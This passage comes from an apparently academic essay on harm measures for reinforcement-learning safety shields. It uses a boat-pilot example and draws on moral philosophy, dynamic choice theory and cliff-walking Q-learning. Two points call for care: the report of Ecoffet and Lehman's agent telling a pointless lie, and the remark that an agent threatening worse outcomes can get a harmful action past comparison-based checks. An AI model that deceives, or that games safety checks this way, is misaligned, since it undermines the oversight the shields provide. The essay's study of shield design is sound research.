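| Limit of 0.01, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Limit of 0.5, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With a shield in place, all four agents did about equally well and none lost through a collision. With the shield off, the agent that had trained without one did best. Shields had kept the others from experiencing the consequences of a dangerous turn, and penalties only partly made up for this. So the shield prevented harm while it was running, but the agents trained with it still needed it. The horizon stayed at 15 in these games, so they don't show how many collisions a check that stopped at the next crossing would have prevented.

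### Choices, news and outside intervention

So far, "the next decision" has meant the agent's own next choice. It could also mean the next moment when information about the action's effects arrives, or the next moment when somebody else could intervene. These three moments can come in any order.

Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, study a simulated car that acts every half second but sees its surroundings several steps late. They point out that seeing a given number of steps late amounts to deciding that many steps in advance. Suppose the delay is three steps and, at the car's present speed, the risk of a collision is 0.01 per step. The harm before the car's next choice is 0.01. But the effects of the present action take one step to happen and three more to become visible, so the harm before the car can see them is 1 − 0.99⁴, or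 about 0.039.

The car can still brake during those four steps, but not in response to the results of its present action. Precaution can therefore still prevent harm that occurs before the car observes those results, whereas no later choice can prevent harm that occurs before the next choice. The shields in the paper take such precautions by assuming that a pedestrian can move up to a metre per step. A position that is three steps old could be wrong by up to three metres, so the shield starts braking earlier as the delay grows. In the pedestrian tests, the car never broke the safety rule, although rounding in the model occasionally put it in a state where the shield had no approved action.

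The autopilot reverses the order. Suppose a lookout on board can see after one minute whether the boat is heading for the rocks, and a lock-keeper on the bank can stop the boat by remote control after two. The harm is 0 before the lookout knows, 0.1 before the lock-keeper can act, and 0.19 before the pilot's next choice. The last figure is the right one for judging what the pilot has committed to. The lock-keeper needs the middle one to decide how long it is safe to look away, but it is useful only if stopping the boat would save it.

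### One action or three

Now suppose the autopilot runs for one minute at a time, and the pilot has to press a button to continue. The river is the same, and a pilot who always presses the button still wrecks with probability 0.19. But the trip now consists of three actions, with next-decision harms of 0, 0.1 and 0.1. A shield that blocks anything above 0.1 would stop the three-minute autopilot but allow all three one-minute runs.

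Neither division is mathematically preferable, because Sutton and colleagues allow any two options taken in sequence to count as a single option. The locked autopilot does differ from the one with the button, which lets the pilot stop before the second rock. But if the pilot never uses the button, it changes the verdict without changing how often the boat wrecks.

Moral philosophers have found the same problem in rules that forbid an act when its risk of wronging someone exceeds a limit. *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (Tarsney) discusses a case from *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006). Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot. The rule permits killing a skier who intends to kill, but not an innocent one who is a threat by accident, and nobody knows whether either skier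 is innocent. If each has a 0.09 chance of being innocent and the limit is 0.1, the rule permits each shot. But the chance that at least one is innocent is about 0.17, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both. It would be odd if the answer depended on whether the skiers were shot with one bullet or two.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows that how we divide actions can also matter for good outcomes. A donor could give $10,000 to each of two artists, but each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly too small to justify diverting that money from the poor. If the two gifts are treated as a single gift of $20,000, the combined chance of a masterpiece is large enough to justify it.

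Tarsney suggests counting choices by what the agent can control independently. A marksman who could spare either skier makes two choices, even with one bullet. By this standard the locked autopilot is one action, since the pilot can't have the first minute without the other two, and describing it as three wouldn't get it past the shield. Tarsney concedes that this answer isn't worked out, and that it awkwardly permits shooting both skiers with one bullet only if the marksman could also have shot them separately. The unused button on the autopilot has the same effect. Limiting a sequence's total risk would remove that loophole, but such limits have their own difficulties.

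### The order of the three horizons

Once we have fixed the decision points, the measures for any single action always come in the same order:

Immediate harm ≤ next-decision harm ≤ least future harm

Least future harm is the probability of harm if every later choice is the safest one available. The proof uses the earlier point that a longer horizon can't lower the probability of harm if the policy stays the same.

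1. At least one time step passes before the next decision, so N is at least 1 and H₁ is part of H_N.
2. H_N is in turn part of H, so whatever policy π the agent follows later, Pr(H_N | s, a) ≤ Pr^π(H | s, a).
3. The left-hand side is the same for every π, because π makes no difference until the next decision point. Since it is no greater than the harm under any later policy, it is no greater than the harm under the safest one.

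If the action might never end, N can be infinite. In that case H_N is the same as H, and the argument still holds.

A check on next-decision harm therefore blocks everything that a check on immediate harm with the same limit would block, and perhaps more. The order does not determine how two different actions compare, which is why (A) and (B) could swap ranks. Extra decision points, such as the autopilot's button, can lower next-decision harm and least future harm but never raise them, because they make the next choice come sooner and leave all the old policies available.

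The measures can differ by as much as 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities. Drifting into the fast channel (C) has immediate and next-decision harms of 0, because the pilot gets to choose again after one minute. Its least future harm is 1, because by then every choice leads over the falls.

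## Harm over all possible later actions

An action like (C) passes both earlier tests, so to detect its harm, a measure must include harm that occurs after the next decision point. The two extreme assumptions about later choices, that every choice is the safest available or that every choice is the most dangerous, require no knowledge of the pilot.

Least future harm of a in s = min over π of Pr^π(H | s, a)

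Greatest future harm of a in s = max over π of Pr^π(H | s, a)

Here π ranges over every policy the agent could follow after taking a. The harm under any of these policies lies between the two numbers. Expected future harm does too, because it is the harm under the policy the agent will in fact follow.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines the same two extremes for states, over policies that can use chance and the whole history. Searching all of those policies would be impossible, but it is enough to search the ones that look only at the current state and never randomise, because *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) notes that such a policy can achieve each extreme. Because of the Markov property, remembering the past doesn't help. Tossing a coin between two actions gives the average of their harms, which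 can't be below the lower one or above the higher one.

### Working backwards from the harm

Let L(s) be the least harm from state s, and L(s, a) the least harm after taking action a there. Then

L(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × L(s′)

L(s) = 1 if s is in F, and otherwise the smallest L(s, a) among the actions in A(s)

The first line is the formula for immediate harm with L(s′) in place of h(s′), so it uses the next state's future harm instead of its present harm. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes this kind of value as the value of playing a and then acting optimally, even if a itself is a poor choice. The definition of the greatest harm, G, is the same, with "largest" in place of "smallest".

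The equations define each state's harm in terms of the states that come after it, so we work backwards from the wreck.

1. The fast channel always leads to a wreck, so L and G are both 1 there.
2. At the slow bank, mooring has a harm of 0 and steering into the fast channel has a harm of 1. So L is 0 and G is 1.
3. When the autopilot has run for two minutes, L is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 and G is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.
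4. When it has run for one minute, L is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 and G is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.

We can now read off the pilot's four actions from the states they lead to.

| Action | Immediate harm | Next-decision harm | Least future harm | Greatest future harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Push off hard | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (B) Set the autopilot | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |
| (C) Drift into the fast channel | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
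| (D) Drift along the slow bank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a limit of 0.1, a test of least future harm rejects (B) and (C). A test of greatest future harm allows only (A), the action that looked worst at the shortest horizon, because no later mistake can wreck the boat once it is clear of the pier.

The gap between the last two columns measures how much depends on the pilot's later choices. It is 0 for (A) and (C). For (B) it is 0.81, the chance that the boat reaches the slow bank, where the outcome depends entirely on the next choice.

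### Choosing between the two tests

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2020), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues score each action by the least harm that could follow it. They acknowledge that a series of bad choices afterwards can still make a violation likely, and they mention the greatest harm that could follow as a more conservative score. A limit on the greatest harm holds whatever the agent does later, but it may leave the agent with no permitted action.

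The conservative test is very strict in practice, because an agent with any freedom left can usually do damage. For example, a parked car with a driver inside has a greatest future harm close to 1. Heck and colleagues built one shield on each assumption, and both shields also take the agent's past behavior into account. In their experiments, the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as a classical shield, which blocks even a tiny avoidable risk, while the optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

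The right test for (D) depends on whether the same shield will still be running at the slow bank. If it will, it will block the turn into the fast channel, so the greatest harm of 1 can't happen. If the shield covers only the first action, or if somebody else steers afterwards, the least harm of 0 isn't guaranteed, because it depends on steering that the shield doesn't control.

### Loops in the model

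The recursion can have more than one solution, and the true probabilities are the smallest one. The state "safe" leads only to itself, so its equation is L(safe) = L(safe), which any number satisfies. If we set L(safe) to 1 and work backwards, every action above the falls gets a harm of 1. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* that giving every state a 1 always solves the equations.

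Value iteration, which *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) credits to Richard Bellman, finds that solution. It starts with 1 for the harmful states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly recomputes every state's number from the previous ones. After n rounds, each state's number is the least (or greatest) probability of harm within n steps from that state. The numbers start at or below every solution, and no round can raise them above any solution, so they rise towards the smallest one.

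An example from Chatterjee and colleagues shows why the rounds may never reach the exact answer. In one state, the agent has two actions. One leads straight to harm, and the other leads with equal probability to harm, to a state where the agent can stay safe, or back to the starting state. The least probability of harm, x, therefore satisfies x = 1/3 + x/3, which gives x = 1/2. Starting from 0, the rounds produce 1/3, 4/9 and 13/27, which approach 1/2 but never reach it. Starting from 1, they produce 2/3, 5/9 and 14/27. If we run both calculations together, the answer always lies between them, and we can stop when the gap is small enough.

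Starting the calculation at 1 fails if the agent can idle. Suppose the pilot can either hold the boat still or run a channel with a harm of 0.3. The greatest harm, G, then satisfies G = max(G, 0.3). Every number from 0.3 to 1 solves this equation, so a calculation that starts at 1 stays there instead of falling to 0.3. Chatterjee and colleagues avoid this by merging such loops into single states before starting the calculation.

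They also let us check someone else's numbers with little computation. If running one round on those numbers raises none of them, each is at least as high as the true harm for its state. This works for both least and greatest harm. Confirming that a number is not too high takes more evidence, but underestimates are the dangerous error for a shield, and this check rules them out.

### Fixed sequences and policies that react

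The phrase "all future action sequences", which people often use to describe measures like these, literally describes a different calculation that can overstate or understate harm.

Suppose a fair coin shows which of two paths is blocked. A walker sees the coin before choosing a path, and comes to harm if they take the blocked one. The two fixed sequences, "look, then go left" and "look, then go right", each lead to harm half the time, while the policy "look, then take the open path" never does.

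If the coin stays hidden until after the choice, no policy can do better than a fixed sequence. A walker who knew the result in advance would still always be safe. The table gives the least and greatest harm in each case.

| What the walker can choose among | Coin visible | Coin hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequences | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Policies | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Sequences picked with foresight | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

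Only the middle row changes when the coin becomes visible, so only policies reflect whether the walker can see the danger. "All future action sequences" should therefore mean all policies, where a policy is a way of choosing each action based on what has happened so far.

The difference is the order of the phrases "for every outcome" and "there is an action". For the coin, it is true that for every outcome there is an action that avoids harm, but false that there is a single action that avoids harm for every outcome. The first claim applies if the walker sees the outcome before acting, and the second if the walker acts first. Over a long sequence the phrases alternate: there is an action now such that, for every outcome, there is a next action such that, for every outcome, and so on. The recursion keeps this order because it picks the best action separately in each next state and then averages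 over those states. Picking a single action for all the next states would bring back fixed sequences.

A test based on fixed sequences can overstate least harm, so it blocks actions that a watchful agent could take safely. It can also understate greatest harm. For example, it gives the visible coin 0.5, although a malicious walker could make harm certain. The second error is more dangerous because 0.5 looks like a guaranteed upper limit on harm. For the boat, reacting to observations makes no difference, because any boat that survives a given plan is always in the same place at the same time.

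Delayed observations create cases in between. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) describes a robot on a 7 by 9 grid with two forbidden squares. The robot and its surroundings take turns to move it by at most one square, and the robot learns the results late, so it has to commit to some moves in advance. The method permits a move only if it would be safe in every state that the robot might observe next. With a delay of one or two turns, the robot can start from any permitted square and stay safe. With a delay of three, on the same grid and with the same moves available, it can no longer do so from four of those squares, two between the forbidden squares and two against the edge of the grid.

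### When some risk never goes away

Neither measure has a time limit. This suits the boat example, because its "safe" state is permanent. In a model with finitely many states, least future harm without a time limit can be below 1 only if the agent has some chance of reaching a state from which it can avoid harm for ever. Many realistic models have no such state.

Suppose that in each minute a freak storm has a 0.001 probability of wrecking the boat, wherever the boat is. The storm risk alone makes the harm 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63 after 1,000 minutes, and the harm approaches 1 over longer times. The table gives the least harm of each action with the storm included.

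| Action | Within 10 minutes | Within 1,000 minutes | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Push off hard | 0.059 | 0.651 | 1 |
| (B) Set the autopilot | 0.198 | 0.702 | 1 |
| (C) Drift into the fast channel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (D) Drift along the slow bank | 0.010 | 0.632 | 1 |

The last column is correct, because every boat on this river is eventually wrecked. But it doesn't help the pilot choose between actions, because it gives the same score to an action that kills within two minutes and one that probably allows hundreds of minutes of sailing. Greatest future harm has the same problem, because it can never be lower than least future harm.

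### A finite window

The simplest remedy is to count harm only within the next n steps, which means stopping the backward calculation after n rounds. Like Tappler and colleagues, Jansen and colleagues do this because harm is often certain in the long run and model errors build up. This limit also reduces computation. In Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze, the program can ignore any ghost too far away to reach the player within n steps.

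They tested a ten-step window on Pac-Man with a simple learning agent and recorded how many of its 300 training games it won.

| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the average score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts, the ghosts still surrounded Pac-Man before he could finish. The larger mazes also had more dots to collect, so the extra ghosts don't explain the whole decline. Still, one would expect a short window to miss encirclement, because the ghosts start to surround Pac-Man more than ten steps before he is trapped.

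Könighofer and colleagues also warn, more generally, that an agent with a finite window may arrive in a situation where every available action is risky. For example, a boat might enter a canal that has no exits and ends at a weir after 20 minutes. With a ten-minute window, the least harm at the entrance is 0, but by the time the weir comes into the window, the boat can't turn back.

Measuring harm only within a fixed window can make the worse of two actions look better. With a ten-minute window, an action that is certain to cause harm in minute 11 has a measured harm of 0, so it ranks above an action with a 0.01 risk of harm now. The measured harm can also jump as the window grows. Without the storm, the greatest harm of (B) is 0.19 for a window of three or four minutes and 1 for a window of five, because five minutes is just long enough for a reckless pilot to reach the slow bank and then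 go over the falls.

One way to fix this is to check what state the agent is in when the window ends. Könighofer and colleagues describe model predictive shielding, which lets the agent take an action only if a backup policy could then bring it to a permanently safe state within the window. This would keep the boat out of the canal. But it requires a permanently safe state, and there isn't one in the storm.

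### Comparison with the safest action

Another remedy is to measure how much worse an action is than the best one available. If the storm affects every action equally, this comparison might cancel out its effect, depending on how we compare. The table compares (A) with (D), the safest action, in four ways.

| Comparison | 10 minutes | 1,000 minutes | As the window grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
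| Harm of (A) minus harm of (D) | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Harm of (D) divided by harm of (A) | 0.17 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Survival chance of (A) divided by that of (D) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Log-odds of harm for (A) minus those for (D) | 1.84 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

As the window grows, the first two comparisons distinguish less between actions, because death by storm becomes likely whichever action is taken. Jansen and colleagues use the second comparison, as Könighofer and colleagues do in their shield, and allow an action if the ratio is at least δ. With δ = 0.7, this rule blocks (A) over a ten-minute window but allows (A) and (B) over 1,000 minutes. Beyond about 1,200 minutes it also allows (C), which means certain death within two minutes, because the probability of death by storm then exceeds 0.7. So this rule also needs a finite window, and its strictness depends on the window's length.

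Cano Córdoba's version compares the chances of avoiding harm (third row). The storm multiplies every action's survival chance by the same factor, so the factor cancels in the ratio. A limit of 0.9 on this ratio allows (A) and (D) and blocks (B) and (C), whether the window is ten minutes or ten thousand. Bengio and colleagues use the log-odds in the fourth row to compare releasing an answer with withholding it. The log-odds change sharply with a small added risk when the background risk is low, and approach the survival ratio (the logarithm of 1/0.95) when harm is nearly certain.

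All four comparisons leave out the absolute size of the danger. Once the boat is in the fast channel, every action is as safe as the safest, so none is identified as harmful. Cano Córdoba gives a milder case, in which the safest action avoids harm with probability 0.75. A fixed limit of 0.6 permits only actions that avoid harm with probability at least 0.6, while a relative limit of 0.6 lowers that minimum to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The fixed limit is stricter in critical situations, but any fixed limit can block every action. Over a series of choices, a relative limit can also permit each choice while the total risk keeps growing.

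### Discounting

Discounting keeps the unlimited horizon but multiplies harm t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, harm 500 steps away counts for 0.7 per cent of its full weight. The only change to the recursion is an extra factor of γ in front of the sum. A steady risk of 0.001 per step then gives a total of about 0.09 instead of 1, so different actions can still have different totals.

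The result can still be a true probability, though of a different event. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) models the process as stopping after each step with probability 1 − γ. The discounted value is then exactly the chance of staying safe until the process stops. With γ = 0.99, the process lasts 100 steps on average. This is a correct model for a delivery robot that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of finishing its job at each step, but not for one that will keep working for years.

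*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) also shows that a smaller discounted value may mean that harm is less likely or only that it is further off, a difference that may matter to a decision maker. With γ = 0.99, an action that makes harm certain in 500 steps scores 0.007, while an action with a single risk of 0.01 in the next step scores 0.0099 and looks worse. Under a limit of 0.1, any action passes if its harm is at least 230 steps away, even if that harm is certain. Raising γ to 0.999 pushes this distance beyond 2,000 steps but brings back some of the original problem, because the steady risk then totals about 0.5.

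Discounting is popular mainly because it makes harm easier to compute and learn. The troublesome equation for the "safe" state becomes L = 0.99 × L, whose only solution is 0. More generally, each round of the calculation shrinks the largest error by at least one per cent, so the calculation converges to the same answer from any starting point. *λ-Reachability* (2026) gives this as the reason for discounting a closely related quantity, the closest that a robot comes to failure, and credits the idea to Fisac and colleagues. As γ approaches 1, the discounted answer approaches the undiscounted one. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) points out that discounting is unnecessary over a finite window, because exact values can be computed backwards from the end of the window. The paper still offers discounting as an option, since discounting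 can give a learning system more frequent feedback.

A test that requires harm to be exactly zero gives the same result with or without discounting. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that discounting doesn't change which states have any chance of reaching a safe region under a given policy. The same reasoning applies to harm, because a positive probability multiplied by a positive weight is still positive. Discounting therefore distorts only tests that tolerate some risk.

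## What the agent could do later and what it will do

Least future harm and greatest future harm are the same for every pilot, because they depend only on which choices are available. Whether the pilot is careful or reckless, drifting along the slow bank (D) has a least future harm of 0 and a greatest future harm of 1. To tell the two pilots apart, we need a measure that depends on how each will choose.

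The expected future harm of an action is the probability of harm after it if later choices follow the policy the agent will in fact use. Write E(s, a) for the expected harm after action a in state s, and E(s) for the expected harm from s before the agent has chosen. Then

E(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × E(s′)

E(s) = 1 if s is in F, and otherwise Σ π(a | s) × E(s, a)

This recursion averages the values of the available actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to choose each, whereas the recursion for least harm took the smallest value. As before, the true values are the smallest solution of the recursion.

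Suppose this pilot steers into the fast channel with probability 0.3 when at the slow bank, and otherwise moors. The expected harm at the slow bank is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, which gives the following values above the falls.

| Action | Calculation | Least future harm | Expected future harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Push off hard | 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (B) Set the autopilot | 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.433 |
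| (C) Drift into the fast channel | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (D) Drift along the slow bank | 1 × 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

With a limit of 0.1, (D) passes a test of least future harm but fails a test of expected future harm. The safest action also changes from (D) to (A). If p is the probability of the wrong turn, (D) has an expected harm of p, so drifting is safer than pushing off only when p is below 0.05.

Showing that p is that low takes a lot of evidence. A pilot with a p of 0.1 would moor ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time, so ten safe trips don't settle the comparison between (A) and (D). A p of 0.3 could also mean either that this pilot chooses at random on every trip, or that three pilots in ten always take the channel and we don't know which kind we have. The harm is the same for a single trip, but over two trips with the same pilot, the chance of mooring both times is 0.49 in the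 first case and 0.7 in the second.

### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether to judge an action by what the agent could do next or by what the agent would do next. Holly Goldman (later Holly Smith) introduced the standard example in 1978, and *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) used a variation of it. In the version in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung, 2019), Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, and the book would get no review, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, someone less suitable will review the book.

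Actualists hold that he ought to decline, because declining would turn out better than accepting. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him over his whole life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the two sides can agree about what he is able to do, but they disagree about whether his future failure to write affects what he ought to do now.

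The pilot's choice between (D) and (A) has the same structure. Drifting corresponds to accepting, mooring to writing the review, and pushing off to declining. A possibilist who cared only about avoiding harm would use least future harm, and an actualist would use the harm that follows from the pilot's real choices. Writers on the subject usually assume there is a definite fact about what the agent would do, so p is either 0 or 1.

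Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, reject that assumption. They argue that if a later choice is free, there is only a probability that the agent will make it. In their main example, a doctor called Stella can cure Bob with two injections, but one injection without the other harms him. They then vary what is at stake:

- In one version, Bob dies if he gets only the first injection. With no injections he stays ill but lives. Here it seems wrong for Stella to start.
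- In another, the illness will kill Bob tomorrow unless both injections cure him today. Here it seems right to start.

If the harm event is Bob's death and p is the probability that Stella stops after one injection, then starting has an expected harm of p in both versions. Not starting has an expected harm of 0 in the first version and 1 in the second. Expected future harm therefore matches both intuitions for any p between 0 and 1. Least future harm is 0 for both choices in the first version, so it doesn't count against starting. Standard actualism, with p equal to 1, has trouble with the second version because Bob then dies whether or not Stella starts.

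### Bad outcomes and easy excuses

The main objection to possibilism is that following it one step at a time can produce the worst result. It implies that Procrastinate ought to accept even if he is certain not to write the review and a missing review would be disastrous. Possibilists such as Patricia Greenspan and Michael Zimmerman reply that he has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, but that given that he won't write, he ought to decline. That may be a good answer about duty, but in giving it they concede the point that matters for preventing harm, because he won't write the review and somebody has to act on that fact.

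Christopher Woodard supports the objection with a case that doesn't involve morality. Smith would enjoy a trip but is afraid of flying, and would stay at home even after buying a plane ticket. Buying the ticket looks foolish, even though Smith could board the plane. Zimmerman replies that what "matters, according to possibilism, is what one can control", and Smith has full control over boarding. The appeal to control is also the best argument for possibilism. The pilot can choose not to make the wrong turn, so a pilot who cites it as a reason to avoid the slow bank is treating a free choice as if it were an external obstacle, like a rock or a storm.

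Possibilists object that actualism excuses people because of their own faults. Procrastinate escapes a duty that a more reliable colleague would have, only because he is unreliable. The encyclopedia also describes a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could refrain from killing anyone on either day, yet on an actualist view he ought to kill someone today.

Jackson and Pargetter reply that the answer depends on which options we compare. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes their distinction between evaluating options and selecting the set to evaluate. If the options are "accept" and "decline", Procrastinate ought to decline. If they include "accept and write", he ought to do that. He can't do both, but he can still meet every obligation he has, as Jackson and Pargetter insist a person must always be able to do. If he accepted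 and wrote, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write after accepting, so the duty to decline would disappear.

This escape doesn't work when later choices are a matter of chance, a problem that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) discusses. A pilot who drifts and then moors hasn't shown that the 0.3 was wrong, because the risk was real at the pier even though the pilot didn't take the channel this time. So a pilot can follow the best possible course from start to finish and still have begun with an action that fails the test.

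The charge of making excuses is weaker against a measure of harm than against a theory of duty. An expected harm of 0.3 doesn't excuse the pilot, because the pilot's own likely behaviour is what makes it so high. *Effective altruism's underspecification problem* (Timmerman, 2019) defends a hybrid along these lines, with possibilism as the standard of right action and actualism as the procedure for deciding. In the boat case, we could judge the pilot's conduct by the safest course available and still use expected harm to decide whether the boat should leave the pier.

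Part of the objection still applies. Suppose the harm event is "more than one person dies", and a check permits whichever action has the lowest expected harm. The expected harm is 0 if the murderer kills today and 1 if the murderer refrains, so the check approves the killing. An agent that would do something worse if blocked can get a harmful action past any check that only compares the options.

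Timmerman and Philip Swenson have pointed out that possibilism can also excuse people. Their character Andy will give to charity tomorrow only if he reads some moral philosophy tonight, which he finds tedious. He could play video games tonight and still give tomorrow, so possibilists have to permit the games, although he won't give if he plays them. Least future harm has the same weakness when applied to precautions. If, before setting out, the pilot asked the lock-keeper to chain off the fast channel, the expected harm of (D) would fall from 0.3 to 0, but its least future harm would be 0 with or without the chain.

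### What the agent can settle now

Goldman was one of the first defenders of actualism, but she revised the view in the 1978 paper that introduced Professor Procrastinate. Her 1976 paper evaluates the actions immediately available to the agent by what would follow each, and then moves on to the next step. In the later paper she considered actions that happen at the same time. In her example, Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck and is about to change lanes illegally, without accelerating. If she isn't going to accelerate, she ought to stay in her lane. If she is going to change lanes, she ought to accelerate, because that disrupts the traffic less. If she followed both pieces of advice, she would stay in her lane and accelerate into the back of the truck.

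Goldman concluded that we shouldn't treat anything the agent is currently deciding as fixed. In her revised view, a sequence of actions is an option only if the agent would carry it out if she now wanted to. Douglas Portmore's "securitism" (2011) develops this idea. A course of action counts as an option if the agent could secure it now by forming some intention, without having to adopt unreasonable beliefs or desires. An action is permissible if it belongs to one of the best courses the agent can secure.

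In the boat example, this makes the dispute about "could" and "would" a factual question. If a firm decision at the pier to moor would ensure that the pilot follows through at the slow bank, the relevant harm of (D) is 0. If the pilot would still take the channel three times in ten whatever they had decided, it is 0.3.

Critics of securitism argue that it still excuses people whose resolutions never hold. Jacob Ross objects that its verdicts can change with time. Suppose that nothing Sally intends today would stop her from killing someone in five years, though she can still affect whether she kills one person or two. Securitism counts killing one as permissible when judged today. When the day comes, she can avoid killing anyone, so killing one is forbidden. The pilot's wrong turn changes in the same way, because it is a fact to plan around at the pier but a choice with a harm of 1 at the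 slow bank. The encyclopedia reports no consensus on which of these views is right.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Economists and decision theorists have studied a similar problem in people whose preferences change. Collins explains one cause in *Sophisticated present bias*. A present-biased person gives extra weight to whatever happens today, so an option becomes more attractive when its benefits are immediate. At the pier, the pilot may prefer mooring to the excitement of the fast channel, but on arrival prefer the channel.

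Peter Hammond analysed naive and sophisticated responses to such changes in the 1970s, and Edward McClennen defended a third response, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A naive chooser makes the plan that looks best now and overlooks the coming change. A sophisticated chooser predicts the change and picks the best first step given what will follow. A resolute chooser makes the best plan and keeps to it. Suppose the temptation at the slow bank is certain to arise and only a resolute pilot withstands it.

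| Chooser | First action | At the slow bank | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | (D), planning to moor | Takes the channel | 1 |
| Sophisticated | (A), expecting to take the channel after (D) | Never gets there | 0.05 |
| Resolute | (D), planning to moor | Moors | 0 |

The sophisticated pilot computes expected future harm from an accurate forecast of their own behaviour. The naive and resolute pilots both act on least future harm, which is accurate only for the resolute pilot. Whether resolute choice is rational is disputed, because at the slow bank the pilot has to follow a plan made under an earlier preference and act against their present one.

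Forecasts can also be partly right. Le Yaouanq defines naive decision-makers as people who systematically underestimate how often they will deviate. A pilot who takes the channel with probability 0.3 but believes the probability is 0.02 will choose to drift, because 0.02 is below the 0.05 for pushing off.

*Naive, resolute or sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito, 2018) reports an experiment that recorded both people's decisions and how they valued the problems. Most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and very few were sophisticated. If pilots are like these subjects, many of those who choose (D) will go on to moor and many won't. An observer at the pier can't tell them apart, because both set out with the same plan and take the same first action.

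### Walking along a cliff

A standard example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, shows the same split. Sutton and Barto's textbook describes a walker on a grid 4 squares high and 12 wide. The walker starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. In the version in lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (2021), the walker loses 1 point for each step and 100 for falling, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps.

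While learning, the walker usually takes the action that looks best but sometimes moves at random in order to explore. Weatherwax (2007), in *learn_cw*, a program that reproduces the example, makes a random move one time in ten and doesn't discount later rewards. After each step, the learner adjusts its estimate for the action just taken towards a target. Two methods differ only in that target:

Q-learning: reward + the highest estimate among the actions in the next state

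Sarsa: reward + the estimate for the action the walker really takes next

Q-learning therefore estimates the value of a step as if the best possible actions will follow. Sarsa counts the actions that do follow, including the random ones, so only its estimates include the reward lost through exploration, as the online notes *Temporal Difference Learning* point out. With enough practice, Q-learning learns a route along the edge of the cliff, while Sarsa learns one further away. *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem* reports an experiment with the same pattern, in which Sarsa's route took more steps but was less risky.

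A walker who keeps exploring makes a random move with probability 0.1, in one of four directions, so its chance of stepping off the cliff is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 on each of the ten squares beside it. Ignoring detours from other random moves, the chance of falling somewhere along the edge is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 0.22. The average loss from penalties alone is about 22 points, while a route along the top row adds only four steps. If we treated a fall as permanent harm, stepping onto the edge path would have a least future harm of 0 and an expected future harm of about 0.22.

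Q-learning's estimates are correct for a walker who never slips. If exploration stops after training, the edge path is the best one and Sarsa's detour takes four extra steps. Sutton and Barto note that both methods learn the edge path if exploration is gradually reduced to zero. The walker falls because Q-learning estimates values for one policy while the walker follows another.

The same mismatch can occur when several parties share control. Ecoffet and Lehman trained an agent in which moral theories vote on each action, with votes weighted by the agent's confidence in each theory. In one test, the agent can save people from a runaway trolley by pushing a large man into its path, but must first lie to his guard. The utilitarian theory assigns no penalty to the lie and may favor the push, while the rule-based theory treats the lie as a minor wrong and the push as a serious one.

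Q-learning calculated the utilitarian estimates as if utilitarianism would also decide the next action, which made the utilitarian vote for lying too strong. Utilitarianism often won that vote and then lost the vote on pushing, so the agent told a lie that saved nobody, which served neither theory. Ecoffet and Lehman call this the "illusion of control", a term from earlier work on systems with several agents. When they switched to a method like Sarsa, the pointless lie became rare, and they attribute the remaining cases to unstable training.

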